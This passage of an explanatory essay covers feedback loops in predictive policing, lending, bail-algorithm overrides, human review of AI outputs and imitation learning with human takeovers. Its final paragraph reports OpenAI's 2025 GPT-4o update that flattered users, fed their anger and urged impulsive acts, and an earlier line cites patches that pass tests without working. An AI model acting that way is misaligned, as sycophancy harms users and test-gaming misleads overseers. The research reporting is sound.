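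A larger difference between the areas speeds this up, and so does discarding old records. Real systems often train only on recent records, which Ensign and colleagues imitate by giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. They ran the urn with estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California: 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. The area with more drug use should have had 56.7% of the patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

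So far, the urn contains only crimes that patrols discover. Residents also report crimes, and their calls don't depend on where the officer is. If the model gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts area B's final share at 53.6% in the 10% and 11% example, compared with the correct 52.4%. For the Oakland areas, it gives about 60% instead of 56.7%. Including reports therefore stops the runaway loop and leaves a modest distortion. But this assumes that people in every area report crime equally readily. If residents of one area distrust the police and rarely call, the records will understate crime there, whatever the patrols do.

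Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction for the discovered crimes. The more often patrols visit an area, the more of its records the developers discard. Suppose 90% of 1,000 patrols go to area A, and both areas have a crime rate of 10% per visit:

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes discovered | 90 | 10 |
| Chance of keeping a record | 10% | 90% |
| Records kept | 9 | 9 |

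The remaining records correctly show equal crime rates. But discarding 82 of 100 records wastes data, so the developers could instead keep them all and give less weight to records from areas that are patrolled more often. Neither method changes the prediction software. When Ensign and colleagues applied the correction to a simulation of PredPol, a widely used crime-forecasting program, its predictions stopped drifting and fluctuated noisily around the correct ratio.

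The correction relies on every area getting some patrols. In the urn, the officer chooses his destination at random, so even an area with few balls gets an occasional visit. A department that sends all its patrols to the places with the highest predictions records no patrol-discovered crimes elsewhere, so it has no such records to reweight there. The department also needs to know which crimes came from patrols and which from residents' calls, because reweighting the calls would introduce a new error.

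### What is known about deployed policing systems

There is much less evidence from real deployments. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, there have been few independent studies because the companies haven't published their raw data. A well-known 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, which inspired the urn model, ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records. It found that the software would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods, even though surveys show similar rates of drug use across races. However, no police department had acted on those predictions.

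*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) describes a field trial in Los Angeles that found no significant differences in the proportion of arrests by racial or ethnic group. According to The Markup (2021), the trial compared patrols guided by PredPol with patrols guided by human analysts. The result suggests that the software was no worse than existing practice, which could have been biased by earlier patrols. PredPol's founders conducted the study. Also in 2018, a team led by one of them estimated that in Indianapolis the software would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrolling as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much.

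Patrols can also prevent crime, which the urn model leaves out. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), which tested crime forecasts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, notes that concentrating police in stable crime hotspots has proven effective in reducing crime. If patrols prevent more crimes than they discover, the feedback is negative, and patrolling an area lowers its recorded crime. Discovery probably matters most for drug offenses, which seldom have a victim who calls the police, and least for burglary. Comparing arrests can't separate prevention from discovery. To find out whether a deployed system creates runaway feedback, researchers would have to follow its predictions through several rounds of retraining and know which crimes were discovered by the patrols it directed.

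### Approving some applicants at random

A lender can collect the missing outcomes on purpose by approving some of the people its model rejects. Choosing them by lottery removes the problem with the officer's overrides. In the earlier example, about 10 of 50 randomly chosen applicants would have a job offer, the same share as in the whole group. (Random approval still uses the model for everyone else, unlike a holdout group, for which nobody issues a prediction.)

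If the true risk is 30%, the bank in the example loses an average of $100 per loan, so the 50 test loans cost it $5,000. If the true risk is 10%, the bank earns an average of $100 per loan and makes $5,000 from the test. It can then lend to everyone in the group and earn another $100,000 for every 1,000 applicants.

The test can mislead the bank, but not often. Suppose the bank decides to lend to the group if fewer than 10 of the 50 borrowers default. If the true risk of default is 30%, the bank will wrongly start lending about 4% of the time. If it is 10%, the bank will wrongly keep rejecting people about 2.5% of the time. Suppose also that those are the only two possible risks and that 1,000 people apply after the test. Allowing for both kinds of mistake, the test then pays off on average if the bank thinks there is more than about an 8% chance that the model is wrong.

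In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) works out how long a lender should keep experimenting with a group of applicants who all have the same unknown chance of repaying. Each approval brings a profit or a loss, and also information that may improve later decisions. If the lender values early profits more than later ones, the best policy is to start generously and become stricter as outcomes accumulate. At first, the lender should approve applicants even if their expected repayment rate is slightly below the break-even point, because they may turn out better than expected. Once the lender has seen many outcomes, another one has little value, so the minimum expected rate for approval rises toward the break-even point.

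Under this policy, a lender that stops approving a group never starts again, because it gets no new information about the group. A few unlucky early defaults can therefore shut out a creditworthy group for good, even though the lender has followed the most profitable policy. Wei shows that if the lender instead cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, it should never stop completely, which lets it keep collecting information that can correct its mistakes.

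Wei also discusses an earlier result by Kilbertus and colleagues for applicants who differ from one another. A strict cutoff may prevent a lender from ever finding the best policy, but giving every applicant some chance of approval allows the lender to find it. That analysis doesn't count the losses during the experiment. IBM Research (2021) lists updating a model only on accepted individuals as the most common approach, despite the risk that missing outcomes will lead to worse decisions.

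These results are theoretical and leave out complications that a real lender faces. Defaults can take years to appear, and by then the economy may have changed. Some experiments also cost much more than others. In the example, lending to someone with a 25% risk loses $50 on average, but lending to someone with a 60% risk loses $400. A bank could hold more lotteries just above its risk cutoff and fewer far above it, as long as it records each person's chance of approval. When the developers retrain the model, an applicant approved with a 2% chance then counts as 50 people, the same kind of weighting that Ensign and colleagues use for patrols.

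The experiment may also harm borrowers, because a default damages their credit. Other experiments can harm people who never applied for anything. If a court released dangerous defendants at random, much of the harm would fall on the victims of any new crimes. Existing differences between judges are therefore valuable, because they reveal some of the missing outcomes without adding risk. Chen and colleagues design their method for cases like this, where the data already exist and nobody can run further experiments. A police department can experiment more easily, by occasionally sending a patrol to an area with a low prediction.

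## Whether people can tell when the machine is wrong

A loan officer who overrides a model's rejection may be lending to a creditworthy applicant or to someone the model correctly rejected. Human review makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. How hard that is depends on how accurate the model already is.

### How selective a reviewer has to be

Suppose a machine makes yes-or-no decisions, and a share *e* of them are wrong. A reviewer changes a share *h* of the wrong decisions, which makes them right, and a share *s* of the right ones, which makes them wrong. As a share of all cases, the net gain in right decisions is

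*e* × *h* − (1 − *e*) × *s*

Take 1,000 cases with *e* = 10%, *h* = 60% and *s* = 10%. The machine gets 100 cases wrong, and the reviewer fixes 60 of them. It gets 900 right, and she spoils 90. She catches most of the errors and leaves nine out of ten right decisions alone, yet the number of errors rises from 100 to 130. (If the developers used her overrides as training labels, 90 of the 150 labels would be wrong.)

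The table shows what the same reviewer does to better and worse machines. The last column gives the largest *s* at which she would do no harm:

| Machine's errors in 1,000 cases | She fixes | She spoils | Errors after review | Break-even *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 160 | 15% |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 130 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 12 | 98 | 106 | 1.2% |

If retraining cuts the machine's error rate from 20% to 2%, a reviewer who carries on as before can go from helping to doing harm. To correct as many decisions as she spoils, she has to be (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one, where *e* is the machine's error rate. That is four times as likely at an error rate of 20%, nine times at 10% and 49 times at 2%.

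One way to improve the balance without a better reviewer is to send her only the cases where the machine is least certain. Suppose it is wrong in 40 of its 100 least certain cases. She then fixes 24 errors and spoils six right decisions, so review prevents 18 errors instead of adding 30. However, nobody checks the 60 errors the machine made in the cases where it was more certain.

The two kinds of error may also not be equally harmful. If the machine tends to miss tumors and the reviewer tends to order unnecessary second scans, fixing 60 of the machine's errors could easily outweigh the 90 she introduces.

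### Judges and bail algorithms

Calculating *h* and *s* requires knowing which of the machine's outputs were wrong. Courts don't know this for the defendants whom judges detained, but researchers can still estimate whether judges' overrides help on balance.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm there scores each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommends release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

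The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, as in the earlier test of a model against a strict loan officer. This separates skill from leniency. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskiest, but releases fewer people, does exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

The method still needs an estimate of the misconduct rate for people whom the algorithm would have released but judges detained. Cases reach the city's judges more or less at random, and some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100%.

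Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and they report the same percentages in the later journal article. On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people. About 69% of the judges did worse than a lottery would have, though this figure has a standard error of 14 points.

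Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. That is higher than the estimated rate of 14.7% for releasing everybody, so the judges' selection as a whole was worse than no selection. The estimated rate for releasing only those the algorithm recommended is 13.8%.

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way. The Public Safety Assessment calculates risk from a defendant's age and criminal history. A formula then recommends either cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money, or release without a deposit. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analyzed 1,891 cases from the trial, in which chance decided whether the judge saw the recommendation. The judge agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but the decisions became no more accurate.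 Following every recommendation automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed.

Randomization lets researchers compare the judge's decisions with and without the score despite the missing outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 1,000 defendants, 750 of whom would stay out of trouble if released without bail. The judge releases 600 of these 750 in the group without the score and 620 in the group with it, and so imposes 20 fewer unnecessary bails with the score. The researchers don't need to know the figure of 750, because random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. They only have to count the released defendants who stayed out of trouble. No group in the trial had the tool decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how the tool alone would compare.

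The two studies' findings may be compatible. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they didn't penalize the algorithm for being too harsh or too lenient. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as issued, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. A tool that ranks defendants well but recommends bail too often would do better than judges in the first comparison and worse in the second. In that case, a court might do better to change the cutoff than to rely on judges to override the tool case by case.

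The Dane County results are also less certain. They cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. The data clearly favor the judge over the tool only if an unnecessary bail order is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest, and they are inconclusive below that ratio.

### Knowing something the machine doesn't

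People can improve on a machine's prediction if they know relevant facts that it lacks. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe a machine's prediction as a function of the recorded facts. A judge's prediction also depends on unrecorded facts, such as a defendant's remorse, and on noise, such as the judge's fatigue. Overriding the machine is likely to help if the unrecorded facts improve the judge's prediction more than the noise worsens it.

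The best and worst judges in Angelova and colleagues' study differed in whether they could tell when the algorithm was wrong. Both groups overrode it about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the recorded facts. The researchers then built a new algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from those facts alone. The better judges made better decisions than the new algorithm predicted for them, so they must have known something useful that wasn't in its inputs. The weaker judges made worse decisions than it predicted, so whatever else they considered was making their decisions worse.

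In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After a defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable change in misconduct.

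Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County provide one of the best examples of people catching a machine's mistakes. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls about possible neglect or abuse. A technical fault made some of the model's inputs wrong, often by entering a zero where the real value was higher. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 calls to recalculate the scores and check what the workers had done.

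Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers ordered an investigation for almost 60% of those whose score was too low because of the fault, compared with around 30% of the others. Investigators offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the first group but only 15% in the second, which supports the workers' decisions.

Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The tool marked some calls for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss one. They dismissed 34% of all marked calls and 43% of those marked by mistake. That ratio is far from the nine to one in the arithmetic above, though the comparison is too harsh on the workers, because dismissing a correctly scored call can be the right decision. The score measures only one of the things that matter, and a worker may have learned from the caller that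 the child is safe.

The workers could notice this fault because they heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct figures. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. A model that has learned a false pattern is harder to catch. If a pneumonia model treats asthma as a sign of low risk, the patient's chart is still accurate, so a doctor would find no discrepancy in the data to make her doubt the model's reasoning.

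*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 292 people in Switzerland predicted how American high school students had ranked in a math test. A group of 184 could adjust a recommended prediction, which came from a statistical model or from another person. These reviewers had no more information than the model used, which was the same nine facts about each student.

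Sele and Chugunova found that people who adjusted a machine's predictions made them less accurate. The further a recommendation was from the truth, the less likely people were to adjust it, and when they did adjust a bad one, they made smaller changes. This is worrying for anyone who relies on reviewers to stop the worst mistakes.

A possible explanation is that the model's biggest errors involve students whose results don't fit their profiles. Suppose a student expects to earn a doctorate and has taken an advanced exam, but does badly on the test. The model predicts a high rank, and a person reading the same profile has no reason to doubt the prediction. If so, the result arises partly because reviewers had only the profile to go on, and we shouldn't expect it to carry over to a hotline worker who has just spoken to the caller. Sele and Chugunova say that the effect of human review probably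 depends on how reliable the tool is, how expert the reviewer is, and whether she can see and understand the inputs.

Some errors are impossible to detect in advance. If a patient with a 2% risk falls ill, the prediction that she would stay healthy was wrong, but it may have been the best anyone could make. Suppose people could recognize only 30 of a machine's 100 errors from the available facts. Then *h* can't exceed 30% except by luck, and at an error rate of 10% the reviewer could spoil no more than 3.3% of the right decisions before the review added more errors than it removed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial risk tools with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. These tools are often wrong, but a judge may be unable to tell which predictions are the wrong ones.

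### Following the score too closely, or not at all

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error it causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, for example by ordering an unnecessary invasive test. Earlier research found that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely on the machine too much, and that having to answer to others for a decision makes them more careful.

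Complete automation bias means that *h* and *s* in the formula are both zero. The reviewer then makes the decisions no worse than the machine alone would, but she doesn't improve them either, and she still has to be paid. The harm is relative to what she would have decided without the machine. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants in a simulated process, with support from a supposed AI system either before or after their own judgment. Incorrect support affected their decisions.

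People may also trust a recommendation more because of its source. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants followed statistical recommendations more closely than human ones, even though they knew that both sources were equally accurate on average and the two recommendations never differed by more than two percentiles.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people disregard a system after seeing it make mistakes. This raises both *h* and *s*. Someone who overrides outputs at random improves the results only if the machine is wrong more than half the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias involves diagnosing a present condition, such as a fault in an aircraft, while research on aversion mostly involves predicting what people will do. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

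College admissions officers in a recent experiment seem to have paid little attention to the exact score a model gave each applicant. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission to a selective American university. The models used the same inputs and were about equally accurate, but were trained on slightly different past data. The two models placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, officers saw one model's score, chosen at random, next to the essays, grades and letters. Showing officers the more favorable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores differed a lot.

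This shows that the officers didn't let an arbitrary difference between models decide who got in. Lee and colleagues note that it doesn't show whether the decisions were right, and admissions may have no single right answer. Officers who ignore the scores can't be misled by them, but they also lose any help that good scores could give. The university had also told officers to treat the score as a rough signal for deciding what to read first, so they had less reason to rely on it in the final decision.

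In this experiment, the score had almost no effect on admission, so the feedback coefficient was also close to zero, even though a model that predicts admission could easily be self-fulfilling. A model retrained on that year's decisions would have learned mainly from the officers' own judgment.

### Practice, fatigue and feedback

Reviewers could learn to override better if they found out how their overrides turned out. But roughly half of the overrides in Angelova and colleagues' data were detentions, and a judge who detains someone can't find out whether the detention was needed. Judges may still hear about releases that went wrong. This feedback is one-sided, like the feedback doctors get from coma patients, so experience alone is likely to push judges towards detention.

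In this court, years on the bench had no significant relationship with how well a judge did compared with the algorithm. Yet skill was fairly stable. A judge's results in the first half of the cases predicted the results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance variation. It would therefore make sense to let the most skilled judges override more freely and restrict the others, as Angelova and colleagues suggest.

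It is hard to identify the skilled judges. Even with about 600 cases per judge in the city, the estimates for individuals were too imprecise to rely on. Judges' backgrounds gave few clues, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better performers. A hospital trying to work out which doctors should override a model would usually have much less data and the same problem with missing outcomes.

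People also change as they get used to a machine. They may check less as their trust grows, start ignoring alerts because there are so many, or learn when the machine tends to be wrong. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance had dealt with changes of this kind. They propose measuring several effects separately. Suppose a doctor sees 100 seriously ill patients in each of these situations (the numbers are invented):

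| Situation | Patients the doctor identifies |
|---|---|
| Has never had alerts | 70 |
| First day with alerts | 80 |
| After a year with alerts | 74 |
| After a year, on a day when the alerts are off | 65 |

The immediate effect of the alerts is a gain of 10 patients. As the doctor gets used to them, the gain shrinks by six, so the overall gain after a year is four. The doctor has also become worse at working without alerts, and now misses five patients she would once have noticed. Wang and Baiocchi call the first loss the habituation effect and the second the skilling effect.

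A short trial would show the gain of 10. A trial that switches the alerts on and off from one patient to the next could also be misleading, because the doctor's experience with the alerts would affect her decisions without them. The Dane County trial likewise provided the score in some cases and not others. An earlier analysis found no sign that one case affected the next, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

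Reviewers with too much to check look for shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who supervise software agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks on their own. The developers found it hard to review the agents' code, and one way they coped was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the aim as efficient rather than perfect oversight.

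Tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. A developer who relies entirely on them has an *h* of zero for all other errors. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite earlier work on patches that pass their tests but don't work properly.

Besides watching an agent run and reviewing the result, the developers set limits and planned the work with it before it started. Prevention doesn't depend on anyone spotting a mistake, an advantage that the override arithmetic leaves out. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it even when nobody is watching.

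The interviews don't show how many errors the developers caught. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and all were experienced users of such agents. They may well be better at supervision than most people, who could therefore have even more difficulty.

### Whether oversight rules assume too much

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that policies requiring human oversight assume people have an ability that nobody has shown they have. European law, for example, gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of that intervention. Mosene, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) find that such rules have spread with little evidence about the conditions in which people make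 these decisions.

Much evidence supports Green's view. Besides discussing bail judges, Angelova and colleagues cite research showing that hiring managers who often overrode a test made worse hires. They also cite a study of patients with an irregular heartbeat, in which most of the doctors' departures from treatment guidelines had no measurable justification. Wang and Baiocchi list a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues among the work on how people and algorithms can work badly together. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that there is little evidence on when overriding the tools helps.

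Overrides can be unfair as well as inaccurate. Lee and colleagues describe a study of Kentucky, where judges were more likely to replace the recommended default with harsher bond conditions when the defendant was Black. But they also describe a study of Allegheny County's hotline, where workers' judgment reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children to 9%. It would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone.

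People sometimes do have the ability that Green questions. The Allegheny workers also noticed many scores that were too low, and a tenth of the bail judges beat the algorithm. The workers had information that the machine lacked and the training to use it, and the better judges seem to have had similar advantages. Green's argument is still sound about the burden of proof. An agency that relies on human review to make a system safe should have evidence that its own reviewers, with their caseload and information, correct more errors than they introduce.

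Reviewers who reduce a machine's average accuracy may still be worth keeping, because the machine's error rate can jump when something breaks, and a reviewer may be most useful then. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a month and is normally wrong in 2% of them, but a fault raises this to 30% for one month of the year. A reviewer fixes 60% of the errors and spoils 2% of the right decisions. She adds about 84 errors in total over the 11 normal months but prevents 166 in the bad month, so anyone who evaluated her only in a normal month would recommend removing her, even though she reduces errors over the year.

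She can provide this protection only if she still knows how to do the work without the machine. If she has had little to correct for 11 months, habituation may have lowered her *h* by the time there is an error to catch.

Testing reviewers' ability directly is difficult, because deliberately showing a child-welfare worker a false score could put a child at risk. Researchers can instead randomize whether people see a score at all, as in Dane County, or which of two equally accurate models supplies it, as in the admissions experiment. Neither method shows how people respond to a serious malfunction, so to study that, researchers depend on accidents like the one in Allegheny County and on organizations that admit to them. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that such faults are fairly common but that organizations don't often disclose them.

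## Training on human corrections, ratings and silence

A supervisor who takes over the controls of a learning robot can prevent an accident and teach the robot at the same time. For many robots, developers record what the supervisor did in each situation and train the robot to do the same, so her correction becomes the right answer in the next training set. The doctor who vaccinated the breathless patient couldn't correct the influenza score this way, because it learns from outcomes rather than actions, and her patient's good health seemed to confirm the low score.

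### Why copying an expert isn't enough

Developers can use imitation learning to teach a car to steer itself. They record how a skilled driver turns the wheel in each situation, then train a policy (a model that chooses actions) to do the same. A skilled driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the records contain almost no examples of how to get back from the edge. Once the car drifts there, it will probably make more mistakes, because its training didn't cover that situation.

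*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit on how much worse a policy can do than the expert it imitates. If the policy makes a mistake in a share ε of the situations the expert encounters, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then over *T* steps its total loss can exceed the expert's by up to *T*²ε. For 100 steps at a 1% error rate, the limit is 100² × 0.01 = 100. The policy could reach that loss only by getting every step wrong, so the limit guarantees nothing in this case.

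The number of bad steps can grow with the square of the task's length because a longer task gives the car more chances to make its first mistake and leaves more steps to go wrong afterwards. If the car never recovers from its first mistake, an error rate of 1% per step leads to about 37 bad steps out of 100 on average. At 0.1%, the average is 4.9 bad steps out of 100 but 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the length of the drive almost quadruples the number of bad steps. If the car could recover from each mistake immediately, doubling the length would only double that number.

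### The DAgger algorithm

Ross and colleagues' solution is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task. The developers record each situation and the expert's action, and train a first policy on these records.
2. The policy performs the task and gets into situations of its own, including bad ones.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action she would have taken.
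4. The developers add the new records to all the old ones and train the next policy on everything.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the version that does best in tests.

The expert can also control some steps herself in early rounds, because a poor first policy may spend most of its time in situations a better one would never reach.

DAgger is a feedback loop because each policy determines which situations enter the next training set. A policy's mistakes lead it into the situations where the expert's advice is most needed, and that advice is added to the training data. The bank's mistaken rejections, by contrast, kept the outcomes that could have corrected them out of the data.

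Under DAgger's assumptions, the extra cost is at most about *uT*ε, plus an amount that doesn't grow with the length of the task. Here *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. For 100 steps at 1% error, *uT*ε is 1 if *u* is 1, and 5 if *u* is 5. The guarantee relies on these conditions:

- The expert can recover from the policy's mistakes. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit grows with the square of the length again.
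- A policy of the type the developers are training can match the expert in the situations that all the versions encountered, with an average error of only ε. This may be harder than matching her on her own drives, so a 1% error rate here is a stricter requirement than a 1% error rate in plain imitation.
- The loss is strongly convex, so that retraining on the whole history has "no regret", as in Farina and Perdomo's stability result.
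- There are enough rounds, roughly in proportion to *u* times *T*.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. With plain imitation, more laps from the human expert didn't help, because the laps were very similar and never showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. With an earlier method that also let the policy influence which situations it was trained on, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

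In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitating policy sometimes got stuck against an obstacle because the planner had never been in that position. DAgger's policies also got stuck in the early rounds, but the planner then labeled those situations, and later policies learned to get free.

### Takeovers by people

In the basic version of DAgger, the policy stays in control while the expert only records what she would have done. A real robot could break something if nobody intervenes, so people usually take over, and the developers train the policy on what those people do while in control.

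Recent systems have made large gains this way. In *ARMADA* (2025), a robot detects its own likely failures and signals a person for help. Its success rate rose by 25.9% on average over three rounds, more than four times the improvement from Sirius, an earlier method that needs a person to watch the robot constantly. Much of the gain came from "rewinding", which helps the robot out of states that are hard to recover from. For example, a mug that falls off its holder may land on its side, and even a human operator has trouble using the robot to pick it up from there. This is the problem of a large *u*, because the robot learns little from a takeover if the person can't recover either.

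*AutoIntervene* (2026) raised the average success rate on seven tasks by 49.1 percentage points in two rounds. It hands control back automatically once the robot is in a situation its training data cover, so the recording contains mostly the failure and the recovery. It did better than recording additional full demonstrations, with about 74% less recorded control time. It also did better than letting operators decide when to hand back control, because they often continued into parts of the task the robot could already do. (The two systems' gains aren't comparable, since the tasks differ.)

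The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports that when robots were trained to fold clothes, additional expert demonstrations helped less and less, while human takeovers at the points where the robot failed kept improving it. We would expect this from the theory of DAgger.

Taking over from the robot can distort the data, though. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) explains that control switches abruptly and the person needs a moment to react, which is a particular problem when the robot is pressing against something. The person may also move so differently from the robot that the recording covers situations the robot would never reach by itself. In the paper's alternative, the person nudges the robot while it keeps moving, and the system records both the robot's command and the nudge.

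Even then, the person may not know the best action. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience operating robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. For each correction, the researchers estimated whether the human's action would turn out better than the one the robot had been about to take. By these estimates, the human action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats human takeovers of humanoid robots as data of mixed quality, because these robots are complex to operate.

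One response is to learn from the takeover itself, without copying what the operator did next. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, a method that penalizes the robot when a takeover starts. A clumsy operator can still tell that something is going wrong, even if her own solution isn't worth imitating.

### When corrections add errors

The reviewer described earlier, who fixed 60% of wrong decisions but made 10% of right ones wrong, does more lasting damage if her decisions become training labels. If she checks a spam filter that missorts 100 of 1,000 emails, the next training set will contain 130 wrong labels, 40 that she missed and 90 that she introduced.

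If each new filter makes errors at the same rate as its training labels, and the same reviewer checks each version, the error rate develops like this:

*e*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *h*) × *e*(*t*) + *s* × [1 − *e*(*t*)]

As before, *h* is the share of errors she fixes and *s* the share of right decisions she spoils. The error rate rises from 10% to 13%, 13.9% and then 14.2%, and settles at *s*/(*h* + *s*), or 14.3%. If the filter starts with 50% errors, the rate falls to 25%, then 17.5%, and approaches the same 14.3%. The long-run error rate therefore depends on the reviewer's skill, not on the quality of the first filter.

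This assumes that the filter copies every wrong label, but a filter that learns the most common label for each kind of email can do much better or just as badly. Suppose it wrongly marks all newsletters from one company as spam, and the reviewer corrects the labels on a random 60% of them. Most of their labels are now right, so the next filter classifies all of these newsletters correctly. If she also wrongly changes a random 10% of the labels for every other kind of email, the next filter could still make no errors, because 90% of the labels for each of those kinds are still right.

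The averaging doesn't help, however, if the reviewer's mistakes are consistent. Suppose she always rejects invoices in a foreign language, which make up the 90 emails she spoils, and always overlooks one kind of error, which accounts for the 40 she misses. The next filter then makes all 130 errors. Consistent mistakes are much more dangerous than scattered ones, so anyone checking a set of corrections should look for patterns in the mistakes as well as counting them.

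### What an uncorrected output teaches

Suppose the reviewer only has time to open a random 30% of those newsletters, and she correctly relabels every one she opens. Developers often store an output as approved if nobody has corrected it, so the other 70% stay in the data as spam. Because spam is still the most common label for these newsletters, the next filter repeats the error, even though every email she examined has the right label.

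Training only on the emails she opened would solve the problem, but the developers would need a record of which emails she opened as well as what she changed. If she chooses which emails to open instead of opening them at random, they also face the selective-labels problem that arose with the loan officer who lent only to applicants with a job offer.

Some robot-learning methods deliberately learn from the absence of a correction. According to *UniIntervene++*, Sirius uses takeovers as evidence of how much people trust the robot, and weights the recorded experience accordingly. RLIF penalizes the robot only when someone takes over, so if the supervisor is looking at her phone while the robot scratches a table, the scratching is treated as acceptable.

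Supervisors may also miss some kinds of mistakes more often than others. The participants in *Q-OIL* tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress. A robot that moves quickly towards the wrong shelf might get no correction until it arrives, and most of the trip would then look fine in the data.

### Reviewers who learn from the machine

A reviewer's judgment can also change, because people learn from the machine. In experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot found that interacting with a biased AI system made people's own judgments more biased. The amplification was significantly greater than when people interacted with other people.

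A machine can exaggerate a slight human bias by learning the most common label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 55% of people call an ambiguous facial expression sad. A model that gives the most common answer will call it sad every time. If people who see the model's answers start calling the expression sad 65% of the time, and developers use their judgments as new labels, those labels will support the model's answer more strongly than the original ones did. Averaging more labels doesn't help, because the people who provide them no longer judge independently.

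The effect depends partly on what people believe about the source. According to The Debrief, participants were less likely to be influenced when researchers told them the judgments came from another person. Glickman also said that interacting with accurate AI systems can improve people's judgment, so the loop can spread good judgment as well as bias. In either case, growing agreement between people and the machine isn't good evidence that the machine has improved. Developers could collect more independent judgments by having some reviewers answer before they see the machine's answer.

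### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

User ratings helped cause a serious failure at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later because of the sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

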